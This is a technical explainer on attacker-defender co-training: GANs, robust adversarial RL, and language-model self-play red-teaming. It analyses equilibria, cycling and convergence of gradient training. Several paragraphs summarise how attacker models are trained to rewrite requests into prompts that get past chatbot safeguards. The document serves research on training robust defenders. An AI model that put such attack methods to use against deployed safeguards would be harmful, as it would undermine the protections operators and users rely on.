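# Attacker-Defender Co-Training Outside Image Generation: When It Reaches a Stable and Useful Equilibrium

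## The attacker-defender game and its equilibria

Attacker-defender co-training is a machine learning method that trains two models against each other in the same run. The attacker earns reward for making the defender fail, and the defender earns reward for avoiding those failures while still doing its job. Each model learns from an opponent that keeps changing, rather than from a fixed set of hard examples. Researchers use co-training to make classifiers harder to fool, to keep simulated robots moving when something pushes them, and to make chatbots harder to manipulate. They hope training will reach a point where the attacker can find no more failures. It often doesn't, and even when training settles, the resulting defender can be useless. The terms for classifying these outcomes come from game theory.

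The best-known version of this game generates images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) paired a generator, which turns random noise into samples, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same number, the average of log D(real sample) plus the average of log(1 − D(generated sample)), where D is the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator is trained to raise this number and the generator to lower it. If each network could be any function, the game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this solution if the discriminator reaches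 its optimum at every step and the updates act directly on the generator's distribution. Real training updates network weights instead, and in their experiments the discriminator took one step for each generator step. They acknowledged that the proof does not cover this case.

### The same game without images

The game between counterfeiter and police keeps most of its structure when the players are a writer of prompts and a chatbot. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model rewrite a seed request into a prompt meant to get past safeguards, then had the same model answer it as the defender. In the formal version of the game, a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1, with unsafe replies below zero. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. Wallace,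 Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained one attacker against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, using as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

In control, the attacker is a disturbance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had a second model apply forces to the feet or bodies of simulated walkers, hoppers and swimmers. That model's reward was the negative of the controller's. They reasoned that a wrong friction coefficient or mass acts on a robot much as an extra force would, so a controller that copes with the worst forces should also cope with a badly calibrated simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from this formulation.

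Imitation learning also trains a forger, but this one forges behaviour. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to act like an expert, while a discriminator learned to tell the policy's actions from the expert's recorded ones. The policy, or forger, is the defender here because it is the useful product, and the discriminator is the attacker because it searches for the policy's failures.

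All of these fit one formula:

$$\min_x \max_y f(x, y)$$

Here x is the defender's strategy, y is the attacker's, and f measures how badly the defender does, whether by the robot's lost reward, the harm in the chatbot's replies, or the judge's success at spotting the forgery. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks calls this a game rather than an optimisation problem because each player's cost depends on parameters that only the other player controls, which leaves no single cost surface to descend.

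### One payoff or two

Formally, a game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single function f gives both payoffs. In a general-sum game, each player has its own payoff function, and both can gain or lose together.

Researchers disagree about which of these games to use for attacker-defender training. Liu and colleagues keep a zero-sum core. They add reward terms for output format and for staying true to the seed request, and treat these terms as constraints on the strategies each side may use. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, think the zero-sum version is a mistake for chatbots. If the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign flipped, the attacker wins when a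 prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, since gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a safe deflection. That makes the attacker's task too easy and teaches the defender little. They instead reward the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

Other papers arrive at two payoffs differently. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker's and defender's rewards have opposite signs on harmful requests, but the defender also gets a separate helpfulness reward on harmless ones. Wallace and colleagues check separately whether the attacker succeeds and whether the defender completes its original task. The cleanest theorems are about zero-sum games, so they apply only loosely to much of the language-model work.

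### Two attacks and two filters

Suppose an attacker has two attacks, A and B, and a defender can run one of two filters. Filter A stops only attack A, and filter B stops only attack B. The defender has to pick a filter before the attack arrives. The table gives the attack success rate.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 1 |
| Filter B | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The attacker's best response to filter A is attack B, and the defender's best response to attack B is filter B. The attacker then does best with attack A, and the defender does best against that with filter A, so the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In each of the four cells, one player gains by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies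 that always make the same choice.

The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random. Suppose the defender runs filter A with probability p and filter B otherwise. Attack A then succeeds with probability 1 − p and attack B with probability p, and the attacker's best response is whichever attack is more likely to succeed. The defender minimizes the attacker's best success rate by setting p = 1/2. By the same argument, the attacker should use each attack half the time. The success rate is then 1/2, and neither player can improve on it by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is unique. If p were above 1/2, for example, the attacker would always send attack B, and the defender would then switch to filter B every time, which would make p zero.

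Exploitability measures the distance from such a point. For one player's strategy, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the opponent's best-response payoff minus what the opponent would get at equilibrium. A defender that always runs filter A concedes a success rate of 1 where 1/2 was available, so its exploitability is 1/2. For a pair of strategies, add up what both players could gain by switching to best responses:

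$$\max_{y'} f(x, y') - \min_{x'} f(x', y)$$

Every cell of the table scores 1 − 0 = 1. The sum is never negative, and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Published figures need checking because conventions differ. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half of it.

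If a defender that always filters attack A faces an attacker that mixes A and B equally, the observed attack success rate is 1/2, the same as at equilibrium. Yet an attacker that sent only B would always succeed. An attack success rate measured against the current training opponent can therefore match the equilibrium rate even when the defender is badly exploitable.

When one attack is stronger than the other, the attacker uses it less often at equilibrium because the defence is concentrated there. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time when its filter is off, and attack B only 60%. The defender equalises their success rates by solving 0.9(1 − p) = 0.6p, which gives p = 0.6 for filter A and a success rate of 36%. The attacker's equation puts just 40% of its attempts on attack A, so a log of attempts at equilibrium would understate how dangerous A is. Always running filter A now has an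 exploitability of 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24, while always running filter B has an exploitability of 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54.

### The minimax theorem

If the defender must show its filter first, the attacker always gets through. If the attacker must show its attack first, it never does. In pure strategies, then, min-max is 1 and max-min is 0, and the order of moves decides everything. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes this gap. When each player has finitely many pure strategies and both may mix,

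$$\min_x \max_y f(x, y) = \max_y \min_x f(x, y)$$

where x and y now range over mixtures and f is the expected payoff. The common number is the value of the game, 1/2 for the filters. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, spells out the consequence: when two players' payoffs are exactly opposed, the Nash equilibria are precisely the pairs in which each side plays a strategy with the best worst case. A defender can therefore look for safety against the worst attacker without guessing which attacker it will meet.

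The theorem extends beyond finite tables when x and y come from compact convex sets (closed, bounded, and containing every point between any two of their members) and f is continuous, convex in x (bowl-shaped) and concave in y (dome-shaped). It can fail when f is not concave in y. Suppose a guard chooses a point x between 0 and 1 to minimise the loss (x − y)², and an intruder chooses a point y in the same interval to maximise it. This loss is convex in both x and y, and the order of play changes the result. If the intruder moves first, the guard chooses the same point and the loss is 0. If the guard moves first, its best choice is the middle, and the loss is 1/4. Randomising removes this gap too, because an intruder that picks 0 or 1 by a coin toss secures an expected loss of at least 1/4 whatever the guard does. With neural networks, the loss is generally neither convex nor concave in the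 weights, and a training run normally keeps one set of weights per player rather than a probability distribution over many.

For general-sum games the corresponding result is Nash's theorem, which *A generalization of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* states in its classical form: every game with finitely many strategies for each player has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Conitzer notes that linear programming solves a zero-sum table in time that grows polynomially with its size, but nobody has a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum table. These computations also require the table to be written down, and for language models it would need an entry for every possible pairing of prompt and reply. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, call exact computation of their equilibrium generally intractable for that reason.

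### Who commits first

A developer who releases a chatbot commits to a fixed model that attackers can study for months. This fits the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other best-responds to it.

Conitzer shows that Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide in a zero-sum game, so committing first changes nothing as long as the leader can commit to a mixture. The defender in the filter game can announce that it will toss a coin and still limit the attacker to 1/2, provided it keeps each result hidden. In general-sum games, commitment can help the leader. In Conitzer's example, a row player chooses up or down and a column player chooses left or right. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are (1, 1) for up-left, (3, 0) for up-right, (0, 0) for down-left and (2, 1) for down-right. With simultaneous moves, the row player always prefers up, so the column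 player chooses left and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to down, the column player chooses right and the row player gets 2. Committing to down just over half the time still leads the column player to choose right and raises the row player's expected payoff to almost 2.5.

How often the difference matters depends on the game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studied defenders guarding a set of targets and found that the defender's best commitment was nearly always also a Nash strategy when the attacker could hit only one target. When the attacker could hit several at once, the best commitment was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large share of games.

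Within a single conversation, the attacker moves first and the chatbot reads the prompt before answering, whereas the filters had to be in place before the attack came. Wen and colleagues build their game on this order and use subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender best-responds to every possible prompt. This is stricter than Nash equilibrium, which only requires replies to unsent prompts to be good enough that the attacker would not gain by sending them. Reading the prompt first gives the chatbot a partial advantage over the filters, since it still cannot see the purpose behind the prompt.

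### What "does it converge?" can mean

People put this question to a training run and may mean any of four things.

The filter game has an equilibrium once mixing is allowed. For language models with a finite vocabulary and a cap on length, Nash's theorem also guarantees an equilibrium over mixtures of texts. It doesn't guarantee that a particular network can reach that equilibrium, because no setting of the network's weights may represent the right mixture. Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium by treating each model as a table in which the probability of every text can be set freely, and by penalising drift from a reference model. Their ideal defender also uses the original request and its label as harmful or harmless, whereas the chatbot they train reads only the rewritten prompt.

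The existence of an equilibrium doesn't show that training approaches it. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's reply to any prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium, as scored by the reward model, but they state in their appendix that this does not guarantee reaching one. They also report that the defender's harmlessness rate settled near 100% during training, which is equally consistent with an equilibrium and with an attacker that has stopped improving.

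Training may not stay at the equilibrium. When the defender in the filter game mixes evenly, both attacks succeed equally often, so the attacker has no incentive to keep its own mixture even. If the attacker drifts to 60% attack A, the defender's best response is to use filter A every time, and the simplest gradient updates keep circling the equilibrium. Unequal learning speeds also cause problems. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the disturbance in robust control can converge faster than the controller, which leads to overly aggressive forces and unstable training.

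A defender at equilibrium may still be useless. Equilibrium means only that no player gains by changing strategy alone, within the strategies and payoffs the game specifies. The perfectly mixed filter still lets half of all attacks through, and it has no answer to an attack C that was left out of the table. A chatbot that refuses every request may be at equilibrium if the payoff ignores helpfulness. Pinto and colleagues point to the opposite failure, in which the adversary is so strong that the controller can never complete its task. Such a game can have an equilibrium, but a controller trained to it would have learned nothing about walking.

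## Why gradient training circles or spirals outward

The cycle in the filter game follows from a very simple payoff. Let x be how far the defender leans towards filter A, meaning the probability of running it minus 1/2. Let y be how far the attacker leans towards attack B, measured the same way. The attack success rate is then exactly 1/2 + 2xy. The constants affect only the speed of learning, so gradient training on the filter game is gradient training on

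$$f(x, y) = xy$$

where the defender chooses x to lower f and the attacker chooses y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but it is easier to see what the gradients do if x and y can take any value for now.

### Both players step at once

In gradient descent-ascent, one player steps down the gradient of a shared objective and the other steps up. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players move simultaneously with step size h, the updates are

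$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_t$$

Start at (1, 0) with h = 0.1. The first step goes to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2). The attacker moves towards attack B because the defender favours filter A, and the defender then starts to back away from filter A. Squaring both updates and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

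With h = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps the distance itself is about 145 times its starting value. One circuit takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out. With h = 0.01, a circuit takes about 628 steps and still ends 3% further out. No schedule of step sizes can reduce the distance, because 1 + h² is never less than 1.

### Taking turns

Now let the defender move first and the attacker respond to the defender's new position, so that the second update becomes

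$$y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_{t+1}$$

This small change stops the spiral because it keeps the quantity x² + y² − hxy the same at every step. The attacker's update gives y_{t+1} − hx_{t+1} = y_t, so the new value is x_{t+1}² + y_{t+1}y_t. Substituting the two updates gives x_t² + y_t² − hx_ty_t, which is the old value. For h below 2, the players therefore stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium. From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, their distance from it stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

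Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved the general version in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, where each player has many parameters and its own step size. (Their maximising player moves first, which flips the sign of the cross term.) They also proved that, with small enough steps, players who start away from the equilibrium stay at least some fixed distance from it. Taking turns therefore keeps training from diverging but doesn't make it converge.

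As the step size shrinks to zero, simultaneous and alternating updates both approach the same continuous motion, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. The rate of change of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the path is a circle. A simultaneous update steps along the tangent to that circle, so it always lands outside it. Bailey and colleagues point out that alternating updates match leapfrog integration, which physicists use to simulate orbits because it keeps energy nearly constant over long periods.

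These orbits depend on exact gradients, but real training estimates each gradient from a sample. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the continuous-time version of this game. The average squared distance from equilibrium then grows without limit, and the expected time for the players to get closer to equilibrium than they started is infinite. Alternating updates have the same problem, because independent noise increases the conserved quantity on average at each step. Lotidis and colleagues contrast this game with the payoff x²/2 − y²/2, where each player does best at zero whatever the other does. Noise still prevents exact convergence there, but the players stay near the equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the noise level.

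### The Jacobian and the stability condition

Close to an equilibrium, a smooth game behaves much like a linear one, and a single matrix describes most of its behaviour. Let v = (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y) be the direction in which the two players jointly move. The Jacobian of v, written J, contains its partial derivatives. With one parameter per player it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -f_{xx} & -f_{xy} \\ f_{xy} & f_{yy} \end{pmatrix}$$

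The diagonal entries describe how each player's step depends on its own parameter. The off-diagonal entries describe how each player's step depends on its opponent's parameter, and they have opposite signs because one player descends while the other ascends. The real part of an eigenvalue of J gives the rate at which a small displacement grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. For f = xy, the diagonal is zero and the eigenvalues are +i and −i, so a small displacement rotates without growing or shrinking. Ordinary gradient descent on a single loss has a symmetric Jacobian with real eigenvalues, so it doesn't rotate around a minimum.

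A simultaneous update multiplies a small displacement from the equilibrium by I + hJ, whose eigenvalues are 1 + hλ for each eigenvalue λ of J. If all of these have absolute value below 1, training that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. If any has absolute value above 1, training generally doesn't converge. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the linear analysis doesn't determine whether training converges. For xy, both eigenvalues have absolute value √(1 + h²), so training spirals outward and its distance from the equilibrium grows by that factor with each update.

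Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, worked out what this condition demands of the step size. Every eigenvalue λ = a + bi must have a negative real part a, and h must satisfy

$$h < \frac{2|a|}{a^2 + b^2}$$

A game can pass the first test and still train very slowly. Adding a little curvature to the example gives f = xy + 0.005x² − 0.005y². The eigenvalues become −0.01 ± i, and training converges for h below about 0.02. Even with the best step size, about 0.01, cutting the distance to equilibrium by a factor of ten takes roughly 46,000 steps.

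This happens in real networks. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger trained a small generator and discriminator to reproduce eight clusters of points in the plane. Near the equilibrium, most of the eigenvalues lay very close to the imaginary axis. Over 20,000 steps of simultaneous updates, the generator jumped between clusters without settling. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) still uses the eigenvalue test to analyse convergence. But the test is local, so it doesn't guarantee convergence when training starts far from the equilibrium.

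### One parameter per network

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin later gave an example of failed training small enough to follow by hand, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018). All the real data is at the point 0, and the generator puts all its output at a point θ. The discriminator gives a point z the score ψz, so its only parameter is the slope ψ. Apart from a constant, the shared objective is g(ψθ), with g(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) in the original adversarial loss.

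The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. Since g has slope 1/2 at zero, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there are ±i/2, and near the equilibrium the game behaves like xy but more slowly. Mescheder and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² stays constant in continuous time and that simultaneous updates move outward from every starting point except the equilibrium, whatever the step size. With alternating updates and moderate steps, the eigenvalues of the update have absolute value exactly 1. In experiments, alternating updates circled with no sign of converging.

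Suppose the generator's point is to the right of the data. The discriminator learns a slope that penalises points on the right, and the generator moves left. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator begins to reverse its slope only after that. If the generator started exactly on the data, every slope would give the discriminator the same score, so nothing in its objective would favour the flat slope that keeps the generator in place. The filter game has the same problem at its equilibrium.

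Training the discriminator faster didn't help in this example. But Mescheder and colleagues note that Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved local convergence, under some further assumptions, when real and generated data are spread smoothly through the whole space. The failure arises when the data occupy a thin slice of that space, as natural images probably do.

### Paths that keep returning

With many parameters, the path can be far more tangled than a circle, but training may still show *Poincaré recurrence*. This means that from almost every starting point, the system returns infinitely often to points as close as you like to where it began. A recurrent training run may go a long time between returns, but it never converges.

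This must happen if the system stays within a bounded region and its motion preserves volume. A set of starting points then moves like a drop of dye carried around a sealed tank without spreading into the water. The drop may stretch into threads, but its volume doesn't change. The tank has room for only a limited number of separate copies of the drop, so the drop's positions at some two times must overlap. Tracing the motion backwards from that overlap shows that part of the drop must have returned to the region where the drop started. Preserving volume also prevents a whole region of starting points from shrinking to a single equilibrium.

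*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves recurrence for a large family of learning rules in continuous time. Under each rule, a player chooses the strategy that maximizes total payoff so far minus a penalty on extreme choices. The result holds in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability, and the two players may use different penalties. The dynamics preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoffs rather than the space of strategies. In zero-sum games generally, these rules can converge only if the game's only equilibrium is in pure strategies, so they cannot converge in the filter game.

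Real training takes discrete steps, which can destroy recurrence. Each simultaneous update on xy with step size h multiplies area by 1 + h², so a patch of starting points expands. Bailey and colleagues showed that alternating descent-ascent preserves volume for any step sizes. It also keeps the players within bounds if √(η₁η₂) is less than 2/‖A‖, where η₁ and η₂ are their step sizes and ‖A‖ is the most the payoff matrix A can stretch a vector. Alternating play that meets this condition is therefore recurrent. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) found recurrence in continuous time even when players act through smooth nonlinear functions, as neural networks do.

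### Multiplicative weights and chaos

Gradient steps can push a probability below 0 or above 1, so researchers often use *multiplicative weights* instead. Each player keeps a weight for every action, multiplies it by an exponential of that action's latest payoff, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. Actions that have done well become more likely, and none reaches probability zero.

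Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that this rule also moves play away from equilibrium in games with an interior equilibrium. Play moves towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. They measured the distance from equilibrium with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their result covers players with different step sizes, shrinking step sizes and different learning rules from the same family. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved movement to the boundary for any constant step size. This movement surprised researchers who expected the rule to behave like its continuous-time version, which is recurrent. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes play as fluctuating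 at the boundary rather than coming to rest there.

Training that moves outward to the boundary is bad for the defender because it approaches the most exploitable strategies in the filter game. The exploitability of a pair of strategies in this game is |x| + |y|, which is largest when both strategies are pure.

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proved that multiplicative weights is also chaotic. The proof follows a small cloud of starting points in the space of accumulated payoffs. As long as every action's probability stays above some floor, each step multiplies the cloud's volume by at least 1 + cε², where ε is the step size and c is a positive constant that depends on the game and the floor. The volume therefore grows exponentially, so some points in the cloud must separate exponentially fast. A tiny gap between such points doubles in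 a number of steps that is at most of order 1/ε².

The same argument explains why play can't stay in the interior. Each step changes each accumulated payoff by only a limited amount, so the cloud's volume can't grow faster than a power of time. Exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit, so some path in the cloud must drop below the probability floor before then.

Chaos is a separate problem from instability. Developers could stop a predictably cycling run at a chosen point in the cycle. In a chaotic run, a rounding error can change where in the cycle training stops, so two runs with nearly identical starts may produce quite different final defenders.

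### Why the average strategy still converges

All of this concerns the last iterate, the pair of strategies held when training stops. The average of all the strategies played along the way can behave much better. The reason is *regret*, which is how much worse a player did over T rounds than it would have done with the best single strategy chosen in hindsight. For the defender and the attacker, respectively,

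$$R_x = \sum_t f(x_t, y_t) - \min_x \sum_t f(x, y_t)$$

$$R_y = \max_y \sum_t f(x_t, y) - \sum_t f(x_t, y_t)$$

Add these together and the actual payoffs cancel, because the game is zero-sum. If f is linear in each player's strategy, as it is when players mix over a table of actions, playing against every past opponent in turn is equivalent to playing T rounds against their average. The remaining terms are then T times the exploitability of the average strategies x̄ and ȳ:

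$$\text{exploitability}(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \frac{R_x + R_y}{T}$$

A learning rule is called *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than T. If both players use such a rule, the right-hand side goes to zero and the average approaches equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for networks of zero-sum games. The identity does not constrain the last iterate, which can cycle forever.

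Averaging works on a circular path because each player spends as much time on one side of the equilibrium as on the other, so the errors cancel. With alternating updates from (1, 0) and h = 0.1, the average after 1,000 steps is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium, although the current strategies are still about 1 away. With simultaneous updates and the same settings, the strategies spiral outward and their average ends up about 1.4 from the equilibrium, further than where they started. Simultaneous updates need bounded strategies and suitably small steps to keep regret under control, and regret then grows like √T.

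Taking turns also makes the players' average strategies converge faster. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exploitability of these averages falls like 1/T after T rounds in matrix games with an interior equilibrium. The paper's numerical worst-case calculations suggest that simultaneous updates are limited to a rate of 1/√T. Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes 100 rounds at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower one.

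*Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) presents a version of multiplicative weights designed for players who take turns. Its alternating regret, which is regret measured for turn-taking, never exceeds 8 log d for a player with d actions, however long the game lasts. This gives convergence at a rate of log d/T without requiring an interior equilibrium. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, but the algorithm must still keep a running total for each one, which is as impractical for a chatbot as writing out its payoff table.

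The guarantee is also weaker when the payoffs aren't zero-sum, as in the chatbot game of Paulus and colleagues. No-regret play then leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over pairs of strategies in which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed strategy before the pair is drawn. Because the players' choices may be correlated, averaging each player's strategies separately doesn't necessarily produce a Nash equilibrium.

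### Averages of neural networks

Averaging has worked very well in games such as poker, where programs can store a probability for each action in each situation. A neural network stores its strategy indirectly, in its weights, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their strategies. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) explains that this happens because you can reorder a network's hidden units without changing the function it computes.

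Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network might have two hidden units with input weights of 1 and −1, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the network adds their outputs, it returns |z| for any number z. A second network with the same units in the opposite order also returns |z|. But averaging the two sets of weights makes both input weights zero, so the averaged network always returns 0. Weight averaging can work when the networks have similar weights, for instance when each one starts from the last and changes only a little. It may not work when training cycles through very different strategies.

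The alternative is to average behaviour. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes two ways to do this. A developer can save many snapshots of the network and pick one at random each time it plays, but this quickly takes a lot of computing resources in large games. Or the developer can train a second network to imitate the average, which adds its own approximation error. For a chatbot, the first option would mean keeping a series of past models available and hiding which one is answering, since an attacker who knew could target that model's weaknesses.

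Cai and colleagues showed how to convert many procedures whose average converges into ones whose last iterate converges. The conversion requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, but a network's payoff is not linear in its weights. Researchers who want to train and release a single defender therefore change the updates, using extragradient steps or regularisation to move the last iterate towards the equilibrium.

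## Update rules that make the players settle

Simultaneous descent-ascent spirals outward on f = xy because each player follows the gradient at the point it is leaving. If both players could use the gradient at the point where they will arrive, the updates would be

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h y_{t+1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_{t+1}$$

Run backwards, from the new point to the old one, this update is an ordinary descent-ascent step that circles the equilibrium in the opposite direction. An ordinary step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h², so this update divides it by the same factor. With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by about 0.9901. This is the *proximal point* method. Each player's update depends on the other's new position, which isn't known in advance, so every step requires solving a small game. Extragradient and optimistic updates estimate the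 new point with little computation.

### Extragradient steps

Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976. Both players take a trial step and measure the gradient there. They then go back to where they started and take the real step using the new gradient. On xy, the trial step is

$$\hat{x} = x_t - h y_t, \qquad \hat{y} = y_t + h x_t$$

and the real step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h \hat{y}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h \hat{x}$$

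From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the trial step goes to (1, 0.1) and the real step to (0.99, 0.1). The defender now moves away from filter A on the first step rather than the second, because its update uses the attacker's position after the trial step.

Squaring and adding the updates shows that each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is 0.9901 for h = 0.1. After 1,000 steps the players are at about 0.7% of their starting distance from equilibrium, whereas simultaneous updates would have taken them to 145 times that distance. The players converge on this game with any step size below 1. However, each step needs two gradients, which for a chatbot would mean generating and scoring two batches of conversations per update.

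### Optimistic steps

Popov's method of 1980 avoids the second gradient by remembering the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2h y_t + h y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2h x_t - h x_{t-1}$$

Twice the current gradient minus the previous one equals the current gradient plus its most recent change, so each player is extrapolating to the next gradient. If the first step is an ordinary one, the path from (1, 0) runs through (1, 0.1), (0.98, 0.2) and (0.95, 0.296). The squared distance rises to 1.01, then falls to 1.0004 and 0.9901. In the long run, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2, or 0.9899, so on this game the optimistic method is slightly faster per step than extragradient and uses half as many gradient evaluations.

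Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to adversarial training in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017). They proved that its last iterate converges in games of the form xᵀAy with unconstrained x and y. They then tested it on a generator that only had to learn the mean of a normal distribution. Gradient descent cycled around the answer, and adding a gradient penalty, momentum or extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle but didn't eliminate it. The optimistic update converged, and it stayed stable with gradients estimated from batches of reasonable size. When generating DNA sequences, optimistic training consistently came closer to the true distribution than variants of gradient descent.

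The speed depends on how unevenly the game rotates. With many parameters, some combinations of them circle the equilibrium quickly and others slowly. Kadan and Fu (2020), in *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games*, gave a rate in terms of the slowest nonzero speed ω and the fastest speed ρ. With a step size of 1/(2ρ), the bound on the squared distance shrinks each step by

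$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{\omega}{\rho}\right)^2}$$

If the slowest rotation is a tenth as fast as the fastest, this is about 0.9975, and cutting the distance by a factor of ten takes about 1,800 steps. The fastest rotation limits the step size, and the same step size applies to the slowest.

### What the rates assume

The general theorems for both methods require the game to be *monotone*. In a monotone game, two copies of the players that start at different points and follow their gradients in continuous time never move further apart. Every game that is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player is monotone, including xy, where the copies stay a constant distance apart. In a *strongly monotone* game, the copies approach each other exponentially fast. The theorems also require gradients to change at a bounded rate as the players move.

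*Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) proved that under these conditions the last iterate of either method approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The result holds for a constant step size and any convex constraints, so it covers mixed strategies, whose probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had known since the 1970s that extragradient converges, but they had no general rate for constrained problems.

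No analysis can improve the 1/√T rate, because it matches a known lower bound for these methods. Averages of the iterates converge at 1/T, so in the worst case the last iterate, which is the model a developer would keep, converges more slowly than the average. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, note that convergence is exponential when the game is strongly monotone. Exponential rates also exist for matrix games with constrained probabilities, but Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng point out that the time before such a rate gives an advantage may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

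Optimistic updates are also a no-regret rule, so a player that uses them has some protection even if its opponent follows a different rule.

### Adding curvature to the game

The alternative to changing the update is to change the payoff. Give each player a small cost for leaning away from zero:

$$f(x, y) = xy + \frac{k}{2}x^2 - \frac{k}{2}y^2$$

Simultaneous descent-ascent now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − hk)² + h² per step. The h² term is the same outward drift as before, and training converges when the penalty outweighs it, which happens whenever h is below 2k/(1 + k²), or about 0.198 for k = 0.1. With h = k = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, the same as for extragradient, so cutting the distance by a factor of ten takes about 460 steps. The earlier example with slight curvature, where k = 0.01, took about 46,000 steps, so a penalty ten times as strong makes training a hundred times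 faster.

In generative adversarial networks, the usual way to add curvature is a *gradient penalty*. It charges the discriminator for having a steep output:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_z D(z)\|^2\right]$$

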